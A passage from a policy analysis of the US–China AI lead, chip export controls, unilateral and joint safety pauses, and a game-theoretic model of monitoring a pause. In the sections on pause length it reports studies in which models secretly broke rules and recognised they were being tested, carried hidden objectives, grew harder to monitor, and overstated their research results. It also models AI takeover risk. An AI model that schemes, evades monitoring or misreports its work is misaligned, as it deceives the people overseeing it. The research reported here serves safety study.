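| 2030, strict enforcement, fast Chinese chip growth | 5x | 14 | 8 |
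| 2030, strict enforcement, slow Chinese chip growth | 17x | 24.5 | 13.5 |

Neither column is a forecast of how far behind Chinese models will be. Every figure in the third column would be 50% larger if the doubling time were nine months instead of six. The ratio also includes chips that aren't used for AI research, such as those serving customers.

### Why the measured lag is shorter

If only chips mattered, a compute gap of around 6x would put China 15 or 16 months behind. The measured lag is about half that, probably mainly because methods spread much more easily than chips. If methods spread immediately, the same gap implies a lag of eight and a half months, close to what CAISI and Epoch AI measure. This estimate leaves out the secrecy of some American companies' methods, which lengthens the lag, and distillation, which shortens it by giving followers abilities they would otherwise need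 compute to develop.

Kimi K2.5 fits this explanation. Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute, which amounts to a 21-month lag if compute doubles every six months. Yet it nearly matched GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release.

Another reason is that it can take a year or more to turn new chips into a finished model, so the models released in 2026 reflect the chips companies had in 2025 or earlier. Chinese companies also had chips bought before the controls tightened, and could rent American ones abroad until November. If the compute gap widens in 2027, the lag between models should widen around 2028.

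There may already be early signs of this. EconoTimes reported on 28 November that the limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's next model from November into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 or longer. If Moonshot's releases came 12 months apart, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, adding about three months to its average lag. Other Chinese companies could release models in between, filling part of the gap.

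Compared with the transactional approach, strict enforcement would add roughly two and a half months to the lead in 2027 (last column of the table) and between two and a half and six months in 2030. Counting only chips, the gains are nearly twice as large. These gains are small compared with the delays of a few years in the nuclear cases, but each would be a large fraction of a lead that is only several months long.

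The controls may become more valuable if training keeps getting larger. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the roughly 25,000 chips that trained the original GPT-4 with expert estimates that training could need millions by 2030. A country can smuggle or rent 25,000 chips without attracting much notice, but doing so with a million would be much harder.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

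Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argues that tighter controls only push China towards making its own chips and give up the chance to keep it dependent on American ones. His reasoning is sound, though Nvidia has a commercial interest in it. A Chinese AI company that can't buy Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's. Huawei then has more money for research, and its customers' engineers spend their time fixing its software instead of learning Nvidia's. States that lost access to nuclear supplies often responded by building their own, and there are already signs of this in AI, such as the all-Huawei data centre at Horinger and Z.ai's one-gigawatt site.

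Supporters of controls reply that Chinese chips are falling further behind. David Feith, of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's months-old Ascend 950PR is weaker than the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

Comparing single chips overstates China's problem, because a developer can link more of the weaker chips and supply them with more electricity. Goujon and colleagues rate China as ahead in energy, so it can probably supply the power. Its difficulty is making enough chips, and memory is one bottleneck. Epoch AI's projections imply that Huawei's memory supply will grow nearly seven times as much as Nvidia's between 2026 and 2028. But by the earlier calculation from the same projections, Nvidia's advantage in total computing power would only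 halve, to about 100 times. At that rate, Huawei would need more than a decade after 2028 to catch up. Huawei is not China's only chipmaker, but these figures fit Rhodium's slow-growth case better than its fast one.

Lithography will probably decide how quickly that changes. Chinese factories make their most advanced chips with older ASML machines, exposing the same layer of a chip several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype of the kind of machine that China can't buy. It produced the right light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to go from a first prototype to chips on sale. A follower should be quicker, since it knows that the technology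 works and can hire people who have built it, but going from a few chips to millions would still take much more work.

It is hard to say how much of this effort the controls caused. China's government has its own reasons for wanting to do without American chips, and Rhodium Group expects it to keep pursuing that goal even if American policy is inconsistent. If so, selling China more chips would add to its computing power now without slowing its chip industry much. The strongest evidence for Huang's view would be Chinese companies choosing Nvidia when they were free to, and Huawei losing orders and falling behind schedule as a result. The H200 licences could test this, but only if Beijing let its companies buy as many as they wanted.

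Rhodium's scenarios also allow a rough check of Huang's argument. If he is right that strict enforcement makes Chinese chip production grow quickly and a transactional approach makes it grow slowly, the gap in 2030 is 5x under either policy, but the gap in 2027 is still 12x under strict enforcement instead of 7x. If he is wrong, and Chinese production grows slowly whatever Washington does, strict enforcement leaves the 2030 gap at 17x instead of 5x. Within these scenarios, controls don't shrink the American compute lead by 2030 and might increase it a lot. The case against them has to rest on what happens after 2030, when an independent Chinese chip industry might grow faster than a dependent one, or on harms the compute ratio doesn't measure, such as lost sales and Chinese retaliation.

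### How long the lead is likely to last

The raw lead on released models at the end of 2026 is probably between four and eight months. What American companies hold back might add another one to three months, for a total of about five to 11. In July, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra estimated the lead at six to nine months, which is in the middle of that range.

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely policy is a muddled mix of its two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep the government from fully committing to either. In that case, the compute gap in 2027 would be between 7x and 12x, and the lead would probably grow by a month or two. A lead of six to 12 months through 2028 is therefore a reasonable guess. After that, uncertainty about Chinese chips widens the range. Even in Rhodium's narrowest case, the United States has three times China's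 computing power in 2030, which gives it a lead of about five and a half months. In the widest case, the lead is more than a year.

The main evidence against this estimate is the trend on Artificial Analysis's index, on which Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. But the index gives most of its weight to the kinds of task on which Chinese companies have improved fastest, and the trend follows a short run of quick releases. If Chinese models also overtook American ones on private tests like CAISI's, or kept pace on Epoch's index through 2027 despite the wider compute gap, the estimate would be too long.

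Several things could end the lead sooner. China could steal the weights of a leading model, which would close the gap at once, though the next American model would reopen it unless China could match the American pace. The United States could sell China enough chips to close the compute gap well before China's own factories caught up. Someone might discover and publish methods for training frontier models with much less compute, so that the number of chips mattered less. The lead would also shrink if the leaders stopped getting much out of larger runs, because China would reach the same point some months later.

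Automating AI research could change how long the American lead has to last. Rhodium Group reports that some people think AI that builds its own successors would give the front-runner a decisive lead, while others, including Huang, see it as another step in ordinary development. If the first group is right, the United States only has to stay ahead until then. Otherwise, the country has to defend its lead year after year, and a chip industry that China finishes building in the 2030s would matter much more.

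## Whether a leader can slow down alone and spend its lead on safety

A country that is six to 12 months ahead in AI could use some of that time to make its systems safer instead of more capable. The argument is that chip controls and tighter security would hold the rival back, giving the leader time to slow down and move chips and researchers from capability work to safety work. The leader would speed up again before the rival catches up, so it would still reach the most dangerous systems first, and by then it would know more about controlling them.

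Any of these steps could fail. Several competing companies share the lead, and none can count on the others to wait. The freed chips might end up serving customers instead of safety research. The safety problems might take longer to solve than the lead lasts, and the rival might catch up or attack at the worst moment.

### Proposals to spend the lead

Anthropic has argued for most of these steps. It calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI and warns the United States against wasting its advantage. In June 2026, the company asked AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In July, employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to develop ways to "pace" automated AI research through international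 coordination. Their request has more than 1,300 signatures, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. He asked companies to give evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments to work with industry on the pace of AI, and the United States to seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call but policymakers' reactions were mixed.

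In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still opposes a pause. He thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are large, and companies can build it safely.

The proposed speed limit would bar a company from using a much stronger model to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing it, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model from November to January to improve the safeguards, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then.

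A waiting period delays a company by less than its length, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would double the speed of research, 60 days of work with the old one achieves what 30 days with the new one would, so the company loses 30 days. The formula is:

delay = wait × (1 − 1/speed-up)

| How much the new model speeds up research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
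|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate because even repeating it for six successive model generations would add only 84 days. By the formula, the total would be about six weeks if each new model doubled the speed of research.

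The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used, has a more detailed plan. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with the simplest rule and moving towards more demanding ones:

- The government could order a temporary pause, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.
- It could set minimum shares of compute, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which companies would have to publish. That would leave 5 per cent for capability research.
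- Instead of minimum shares, it could let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to automate AI research.
- Eventually it could cap the risk each company may run, as estimated by independent assessors with employee-level access.

The group's worked example covers the same period as Gan's model, from automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. In this example, the chance that AI irreversibly takes over is 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent under a risk cap, with the United States still ahead of China. The group estimates the raw lead at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It offers the risk figures only as an illustration, and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment,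 which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend.

The example caps takeover risk at roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three companies. Over 18 months, that gives a 42 per cent chance of takeover, close to the group's figure. But slowing down lengthens the period. If companies ran at the cap for 30 months instead, the total would be about 60 per cent, and the cap would have to fall to just under 0.6 per cent a month to keep the total at 40 per cent. A monthly cap therefore limits the total risk only if regulators also consider how long the dangerous period will last.

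*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much political will they need and how much time they provide.

| Plan | Where the time comes from | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | A lead secured by the US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading company's own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is otherwise racing | Very little, with limited compute |
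| E | Nobody makes a serious effort | Almost none |

Greenblatt estimates the chance of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. Even if the whole country acted together to spend its lead over China, the United States would probably have at most about enough time for the shortest version of Plan B.

### What a pause does in Gan's model

Gan's model, used earlier to estimate the catch-up time, also estimates how much risk a pause would remove. The risk at any moment comes from using a capable AI model and from training a stronger one that nobody yet understands. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both risks. The follower races throughout and can also cause a catastrophe.

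The next table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. In the middle column, the danger ends when one country completes the period, for example because it can then stop the other's dangerous work. In the last column, the slower country carries on until it finishes too. The figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts.

| What the leader does | Danger ends with the first arrival | Both countries finish |
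|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Raises safety to 25% of compute at customers' expense, without slowing | 57% | 99% |
| Keeps 5% for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Keeps 0.85% for capability research and 25% for safety | 67% | 67% |
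| Uses only older models in its research | 87% | 97% |
| Holds its monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

If the danger ends with the first arrival, a 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent, but only to 71 per cent if the leader gives its compute to customers instead of safety researchers. Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of all compute, by taking compute from customers, cuts the chance to 57 per cent. This reduces the leader's revenue but not its lead.

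The 29 per cent result supports the AI Futures Project's example less than it seems to, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the group's 75 and 40 per cent figures. Any doubts that a year of safety work could cut the risk that much therefore apply to Gan's result too.

In this result, the leader also uses up its whole lead. The follower catches up after 12 months, and the leader restarts at that point only because it knows exactly when that will happen. It pulls ahead again because it has far more compute. A real government would have to restart earlier to be safe. If catching up took eight months, which is probably closer to China's case, it would have to restart well before then.

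Pausing also does less if AI progress is slower. With a 36-month period instead of 18, racing carries an 87 per cent chance of catastrophe. The best pause begins about 15 months in and lowers that chance only to 49 per cent.

In the model, the leader can also reduce risk by slowing the follower. Halving the rate at which the leader's knowledge spreads lets the leader pause for about 15 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 29 to 18 per cent. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter allows a pause of 13 and a half months and lowers the chance to 24 per cent. Better security at American companies therefore reduces risk in the model by giving the leader time to pause, a benefit missing from the usual arguments about winning a race.

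### Why slowing down late can backfire

When the model leaves out the follower, a risk ceiling cuts the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and a rule limiting research to older AI models cuts it to 68 per cent. If the follower races, both policies raise the combined chance of a catastrophe above the 80 per cent of an open race.

This happens because both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when models are most capable and the monthly risk is highest. The follower keeps going and nearly catches up, so two countries instead of one run very dangerous systems for a long time. The follower contributes 13 percentage points of the risk in an open race, 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the older-model rule.

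AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late. It argues that the risk of moving too fast is highest then, and that the smarter models available by that point could help with safety research and government. Gan's result doesn't refute this, but it shows that a late slowdown depends on the rival also slowing down, being too far behind to get close, or being unable to advance through theft or distillation. Otherwise, spreading the delay over the whole period is safer in the model. The rule that leaves 5 per cent of compute for capability research does this, and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 41 per cent.

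The 87 per cent figure has little bearing on Amodei's proposal, because a wait of two or three months is much shorter than the nine months the AI Futures Project suggests. A short wait applied to every model would still slow the leader most at the end, when each new model speeds up research the most. The law would therefore need a way to shorten the wait if the rival got close, as well as the agency's power to lengthen it.

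### If the first arrival does not end the danger

The pause looks good in the table partly because of the assumption that the winner can make the loser safe. If it can't, then even when a leader pauses for a year and finishes first, its rival still goes on to build the same systems with less safety research. The chance of catastrophe is then 94 per cent with the pause, compared with 99 per cent in a race.

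The ranking of the policies also changes. The best policy in the last column is the slowest pace that keeps the leader ahead, with 0.85 per cent of compute used for capability research. It gives 67 per cent under either assumption. A slower leader gives the follower less to copy, and the longer period gives the follower time to do its own safety work.

It is not clear how a winner would end the danger. It might use its AI to defend everyone against unsafe systems, or to disable a rival's programme, which would be an act of war. In the pseudonymous essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) accuses the company of planning to gamble on something like this. CA23 infers that strategy from Anthropic's behaviour, and Amodei describes the company's strategy differently. But anyone who cites the 29 per cent figure is assuming that the winner would end the danger in some such way.

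A leader that can't stop its rival gains much more by sharing safety methods. If the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, the pause leaves a 62 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 94 per cent. If the follower's safety research stays half as productive as the leader's but the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the chance is 47 per cent. This is a good argument for publishing safety research, although some of it would probably also help a rival build more capable models.

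### What fits into three, six or twelve months

The next table lists what a pause leaves time for, roughly inferred from the earlier schedule for building a frontier model. That schedule allows four months for experiments, five for the main training run and two for refinement. The last two columns use Gan's formula to estimate how much a pause cuts the danger at any later level of capability if the leader moves its research compute to safety, first with Gan's value for the productivity of safety research and then with half that value. They leave out a smaller opposing effect, that the leader restarts with more chips and so moves faster.

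| Pause | Safety work that could fit | Cut in later danger | Cut if research is half as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Test a finished model closely and refine it once more | 43% | 24% |
| 6 months | Several rounds of testing and refinement, or small-scale trials of a safer training method | 67% | 43% |
| 12 months | Train one new model from scratch with a safer method, and test it | 89% | 67% |

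A six-month pause gives about three quarters of the benefit of a 12-month pause, so a leader unsure of its lead gives up less than it might expect by restarting early. But a pause shorter than about 11 months doesn't leave time to rebuild a model whose problems come from its main training run. Developers would have to patch it, or set it aside and go back to an older one.

Patching can work quickly on behaviour that developers know how to measure. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research trained a model to follow explicit rules against deceiving its users. In their tests, the rate at which it secretly broke rules fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But part of the improvement came from the model recognising more often that it was being tested, and a few serious failures remained.

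Finding a hidden problem can also be fast when researchers have full access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model a secret goal, and three of four teams found it within days. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. The researchers had planted one goal and knew what counted as success, but developers examining a real model don't know whether there is anything to find.

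Some safety problems get worse while researchers work on them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods can't yet fully replace reading that reasoning. Pausing would at least keep this from getting worse in a leader's own models, whereas a leader that only slowed down would be trying to fix its monitoring while newer models made it less effective.

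People who favour going fast often reply that safety research depends on having capable models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who argue against racing, describe two reasons for this view. Researchers need powerful systems to study, and powerful systems can do some of the research. If so, a six-month pause with strong AI assistants could produce as much safety research as years of work without them.

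AI already does much of the routine work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That doesn't make research eight times as fast, because coding is only part of the work. If coding took half of a project's time and became eight times faster, while everything else took as long as before, the project would take 56 per cent as long. A team could then use a six-month pause to do work that used to take nearly 11 months.

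The other half depends on choosing good experiments and judging the results, which AI does much less reliably. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reported asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. The models achieved 15 per cent and 2 per cent of the human method's gain, and their write-ups overstated the results. Overstatement would be worse in safety research than in capability research like this, because it could lead a company to restart too soon. In 2025 Anthropic gave its auditing game to an AI agent, which found the hidden goal 13 per cent of the time. Combining many of the agent's investigations raised the rate to 42 per cent.

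Three months is probably enough to find and reduce known kinds of failure in one model, and a year might be enough to change how developers train the next one. Neither looks long enough to prove that a system much smarter than its developers is safe, unless AI gets a lot better at research judgment during the pause. If it does, a rival that has copied or stolen a good model will have the same ability.

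### Whose lead it is

American AI companies are closer to one another than to Chinese ones, and CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month. If Anthropic stopped for three months, OpenAI would probably pass it, and the frontier would slow so little that the American lead over China would hardly change.

A company can also try to create a lead by going faster. Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI risk, wants to keep open what he calls "plan C", in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as early as possible, work on its safety, and release it just before their competitors catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that this amounts to the same plan as openly trying to dominate, since both assume the right people must get there first. SURA stands for the alternative, "Stop Unilaterally,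 Raise Awareness", in which people leave companies they consider reckless and warn the public.

Of the two ways to get a lead, denial slows the rival without bringing dangerous systems any closer, whereas racing makes them arrive sooner. If a company reaches a dangerous level of capability six months sooner in order to spend three months on safety, it gains three months with the actual system, but everyone else has three months less to prepare. Amodei acknowledges that a company in front can pull others towards better practices but also accelerates the field.

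Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes something between racing and stopping for good. A company would stop training frontier models, move its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resume if nobody else paused. It would risk losing a few months to its competitors to find out whether they would pause too. Irving notes that the company would have to interpret ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing. That evidence would probably be easier to judge if the company announced in advance when it would resume and what would persuade it to keep pausing.

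Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Häggström agrees, and thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay that outcome unconditionally. He faults Amodei for making the longer wait depend on competitors accepting it too. One objection is that a delay by one company may not delay the outcome at all, but this is weaker for the leading company, since others distil its models and copy its methods.

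To use its national lead for safety, the United States would need a rule for all the leading companies, or an agreement among them. Amodei asks Congress for such a rule, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors.

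Safety rules could favor the leading companies. Audits and embedded evaluators would cost a small company a larger share of its budget, and a company slightly behind could not use its new model to catch up during a waiting period. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related point about Amodei's September essay, that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow. But a waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier would first delay the companies in the lead. Congress could reduce the problem by exempting companies well behind the frontier and having an independent agency set the waiting periods.

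Critics on the safety side doubt that the companies will keep their promises. In November 2026, signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, a longtime critic of AI development, argues that a company claiming to race more safely than its competitors has an even greater duty to try to end the race.

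Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily check whether this is true, and the pressure is growing. Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November. BNN Bloomberg sees the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days it recommended as a sign that investors are pressing it to keep releasing models.

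The same pressure affects how a company would use the time. Serving customers earns money and safety research doesn't, so a company that had to stop capability research would want to use those chips to serve customers. A loose rule might allow that, and in Gan's scenario most of the risk would then remain. OpenAI reportedly didn't give a safety team the 20 per cent of its compute it had promised, and it disbanded the team in 2024.

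A legal minimum for safety compute is hard to enforce because much research improves safety and capability together. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish most of what they do with that compute, so that any capability gains also go to their competitors. The required share would start at about 5 per cent, low enough for the government to tolerate cheating, and rise once the rules worked. If the rules worked badly, companies might keep their best methods out of the published experiments and so learn less about their real models from the safety research.

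### Whether a rival would let the leader pull away

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes treating chips like enriched uranium, also argues that no country can safely win by a wide margin. If a state saw that a rival was close to building AI that could dominate it, it would sabotage the rival's project. It might start with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks on training runs, and eventually strike the data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argues that the threat could discourage every state from making a reckless bid for dominance.

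A longer lead gives the leader more time for safety work, but it also gives the rival more reason to attack. A lead long enough for a one-year pause would frighten the rival. Cutting the rival off from chips adds to that fear, because the rival can then expect to fall further behind and may prefer to act early.

Strikes and sabotage delayed nuclear programmes by up to about two years, but a delay of only six months could use up most of an AI lead. The Anthropic-Amazon site in Indiana has more than half as much computing power as Anthropic had in total at the end of 2025, and would probably take about a year to replace.

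The threat would probably work less smoothly than nuclear deterrence does. A rival can see a data centre from orbit but not how capable the models inside are, so it might attack too late or for no reason. The leader's most important assets, its methods and weights, are easy to copy to another site. An open strike on American soil would be an act of war against a nuclear power, so covert sabotage is more likely, and defenders can often repair the damage it does.

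A safety pause would be especially easy to misread because, from outside, a company holding back its best model to study it looks the same as one doing so to build a stronger model in secret. The pausing company's stock of chips also keeps growing, so it could restart faster than before. Like the latent nuclear states that Volpe studied, a leader using its lead for safety has to convince others that it will hold back. Evaluators inside the companies could confirm that a pause was real, but Chinese officials would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by Americans.

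### The case against racing

Spending a lead presupposes that there is a race worth leading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that no country should want to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. They describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

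| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 3 each | 0 for you, 4 for the rival |
| **You race** | 4 for you, 0 for the rival | 2 each |

Racing gives a side the better result whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. But both sides would be better off if both slowed down, with 3 each instead of 2. The numbers represent only the order in which supporters of racing rank the outcomes.

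Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this order is wrong because it leaves out the harm racing does to the winner. They list five dangers: misaligned AI taking power, people misusing AI that obeys them, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and people gradually handing control to machines. These rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. Suppose the added danger lowers the payoff by 1.5 for a country that races alone and by 2.5 for each country when both race. The payoff from racing alone then falls from 4 to 2.5, below the 3 from mutual restraint, and the payoff from racing against a racing rival falls from 2 to −0.5, below the 0 from holding back. Each country then does better by holding back, whatever its rival does.

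The example depends on how large the danger is, which supporters of racing dispute. Many of them think that companies can solve alignment as they go, and that losing to an authoritarian state would be nearly as bad as losing control of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible, and that a country can influence whether its rival races, for example by offering to cooperate.

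They also question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. If it couldn't, arriving second would do much less harm. China may already be acting on this assumption. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy of catching up in chips over time, and he expects China to be strongest at applying AI in factories and infrastructure. If the economic contest is mostly about applications, a few months of delay at the frontier would hurt the United States less than the word "race" suggests.

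A plan to spend a lead on safety would escape part of this criticism. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing leads a state to avoid slowing itself and to slow its competitors. The plan drops the first priority and keeps the second. Their warning that racing provokes racing applies to the plan too, because China would still face chip controls and see a rival trying to stay ahead. Amodei tries to reduce the tension by combining export controls with talks on safety. It is uncertain whether China would accept both, but a leader that had visibly slowed down would at least have something to offer in exchange for Chinese restraint.

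## How quickly a rival could break an agreed pause

If the United States and China both paused, neither would be gaining on the other, so the American lead would no longer have to outlast the safety work. Each would instead worry that the other was secretly continuing. The key quantity would then be the response window, the time a state has to act after a rival secretly breaks the agreement and before the breach becomes decisive.

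Nuclear negotiators had the same problem. Gan cites an American assessment of START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, which distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. All three steps have to be finished before the rival breaks out. Suppose a rival needs 12 months to break out. If inspectors take six months to notice, governments argue about the evidence for two, and a response takes three, the agreement works with a month to spare. If the rival needs only eight months, the inspectors still detect the cheating before breakout, but the response comes three months too late.

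An arms control agreement can fail even when violations are detected. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles as evidence that arms control fails. But as they acknowledge, the other governments knew about the violations and lacked the will to act, so better inspections would not have helped.

### What both countries gain from pausing

A leader that pauses alone has to restart before its rival catches up. If both countries pause and continue their safety research, the gap between them stays the same and the pause can last much longer. The table gives the chance, in Gan's model, that either country causes a catastrophe.

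| Length of joint pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None (both race) | 80% |
| 12 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 7% |
| 36 months | 2.3% |
| 48 months | 1.5% |

A 12-month joint pause does little better than the same pause by the leader alone, which leaves a 29 per cent chance. Most of the benefit of a joint pause comes from being able to continue it for two or three years. These figures again assume that the first country to finish the dangerous period can make the other one safe. If it can't, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79 per cent chance.

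### Gan's agreement game

Gan then asks whether two governments would enter such a pause voluntarily and keep to it. In the game, they agree on how much monitoring to pay for, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly continue. If monitoring exposes a secret project in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the two race. If it doesn't, the cheating country gains a decisive advantage.

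Each outcome has a value to each government:

- Both pause: 2.5
- It cheats and gets away with it: 3.2
- Both race: 1.0
- It keeps pausing while its rival cheats: 0.6

Gan calculates these values from simpler ones. Survival is worth 1, strategic control is worth another 4, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries pause and 40 per cent if both race. Two countries that pause share control, so each has a 90 per cent chance of getting 3 (1 for survival and 2 for half the control). Subtracting a penalty of 0.2 for pausing leaves 2.5.

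Without monitoring, each government does better by cheating, whatever the other does. With monitoring, a country that cheats gets a payoff of 1.0 if its rival catches it in time and 3.2 if not, compared with a certain 2.5 for complying. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 per cent.

But monitoring also has to be cheap enough. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for it. The two conditions make one inequality:

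ln((T − R) / (C − R)) / w ≤ (C − R) / η

C, R and T are the values of pausing together, racing, and cheating successfully. The response window is w months, and η is what each country pays for monitoring that would expose a secret project at an average rate of one per month. The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most that either country would pay for.

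In the example, η is 27. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so deterrence requires 0.383 / 12 = 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, exposing a secret project would take 31 months on average. Each country loses 0.86 from deterrence, well below the 1.5 it gains from the pause. The loss equals the gain when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. With a shorter window, each country loses more from deterrence than it gains from the pause.

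Deterrence in this sense is quite weak. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. At the start of the pause, the two governments would catch only about 49 per cent of breaches in time, even if they spent their whole gain on monitoring. A government that insisted on catching 90 per cent would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times its gain. The inequality also shows only that a pause can hold, because both sides will race if each expects the other to cheat.

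### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, neither country's best model improves, so the visible gap stays the same. But both countries keep adding chips. If compute doubles every six months, a follower that starts cheating after two years has 16 times as many chips as it had when the pause began. In Gan's model, quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, so the follower's own research runs four times as fast. Copying from the leader doesn't speed up in the same way, so the window falls by about half instead of three quarters.

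| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from pausing | Does the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

After 18.9 months, the window reaches 6.89 months. From then on, at least one government would refuse to pay for the monitoring that deters the other. An observer who tracked only the gap between the two countries' models would see no change.

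### What moves the date

The 18.9-month date is not a forecast. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the monitoring cost is also a chosen number. The results are more useful for showing which changes matter most.

| Change to the example | How long the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
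| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| A response takes one month to carry out | 14.8 months |
| A response takes two months | 10.9 months |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
| The follower relies less on copying (41% of its progress instead of 81%) | 2.5 months |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

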